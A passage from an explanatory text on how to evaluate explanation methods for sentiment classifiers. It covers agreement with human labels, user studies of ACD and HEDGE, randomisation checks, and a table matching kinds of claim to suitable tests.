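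Murdoch and colleagues and Jin and colleagues tested explanation methods by comparing phrase scores with human phrase labels. Agreement with these labels is also weak evidence for a method when the model is wrong, because a faithful score for a misread phrase should differ from the human rating. A program that looked up the SST labels would agree with them perfectly without ever running the model. High agreement across many correct predictions is better evidence, since those predictions probably rest on roughly the right reading of the phrases.

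### Asking people

Singh and colleagues tested ACD with eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class. Each question showed explanations of two predictions by each of two models, and the students had to say which model was more accurate. One model had 85.8% accuracy on SST, and the other, a copy with a quarter of its weights scrambled, had 79.8%. Each model was right on one of the two examples, so the students couldn't choose by counting mistakes.

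On SST, the students beat chance only with ACD and with plain contextual decomposition. ACD was significantly better than integrated gradients and masking, but not significantly better than contextual decomposition. The study therefore supports the underlying scores more than the tree. It was also small, since each student answered only three questions per method on SST, for a total of 33 answers per method, all about the same three sets of examples.

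The students also ranked the four kinds of explanation by how much each made them trust the model, and on SST they ranked ACD significantly higher than the others. Singh and colleagues used only correct predictions for this part, so they didn't test whether the explanations also made people trust wrong predictions, which would be harmful.

In the evaluation of HEDGE, nine crowd workers tried to guess an LSTM's predictions on 100 IMDB reviews. They saw the highest-scoring word or phrase from each method, up to five words long, and could answer "positive" or "negative", or say they couldn't tell. The share of guesses that matched the model's prediction was 0.89 for HEDGE, 0.85 for LIME, 0.82 for masking, 0.68 for ACD and 0.56 for KernelSHAP.

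These results show that HEDGE's top phrases usually express the sentiment the model predicted. They are weaker evidence that the phrases reveal how the model works. The LSTM was 87% accurate, so a method could score about 0.87 without using the model, by picking the phrase that best sums up the reviewer's opinion.

The model's errors would distinguish the two, but Chen and colleagues don't report them separately. When the model is wrong, a faithful explanation may even lower the score. For example, if the model labels a review positive because it has learned to treat "emptiness" as praise, a worker who sees "emptiness" will probably guess "negative".

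A study of errors could show people an explanation of a wrong prediction and then ask them to predict how the model will score an edited version of the sentence. Someone who learns that "never" has no effect on "fails" should expect "it often fails to engage us" to get nearly the same score as the original. An explanation that only showed a sensible-looking phrase would not help them predict this.

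### Scrambling the network

Randomisation checks, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, test whether an explanation depends on the model at all. One check replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the other trains a new network on the same inputs with shuffled labels. Both produce a network that computes something different from the original, so the explanations should change too.

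Janizek and colleagues applied both checks to Integrated Hessians, using simulated data with five inputs. The rank correlation between the original interactions and those of the altered networks was 0 in both cases, so the method passed.

The checks catch a kind of method that comparison with human labels misses. A program that looked up word scores in a sentiment dictionary would seem highly plausible, but it would give "not bad" the same scores before and after the network's weights were scrambled. Passing proves little, because a method that returned random numbers would also pass. The check is still worth running on one's own classifier, since it needs only one altered copy of the network and a few sentences. If the tree for "it never fails to engage us" looks much the same after the weights have been scrambled, it reflects the words rather than what the model learned.

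### Matching the test to the claim

The evidence for an explanation method should match the kind of claim it is used to support. For example, high AOPC supports claims about which words matter, but not a claim that two words don't interact.

| Claim | Suitable test | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| "Fails" pushed the prediction towards "negative" | Deletion on misclassified sentences | Compare with masking that uses the same output, logit or probability |
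| "Never" and "fails" don't interact in this model | Planted interactions, and predicting the output for masked versions | Use the same filler in the test as in the explanation |
| The model treats "never fails" as a unit | Cohesion score | Compare with random phrases of the same length |
| The scores reflect the model and not just the text | Randomisation checks | Treat a pass as a minimum requirement |
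| The explanation helps people understand errors | Predicting the model's response to edited sentences | Use wrong predictions and report them separately |
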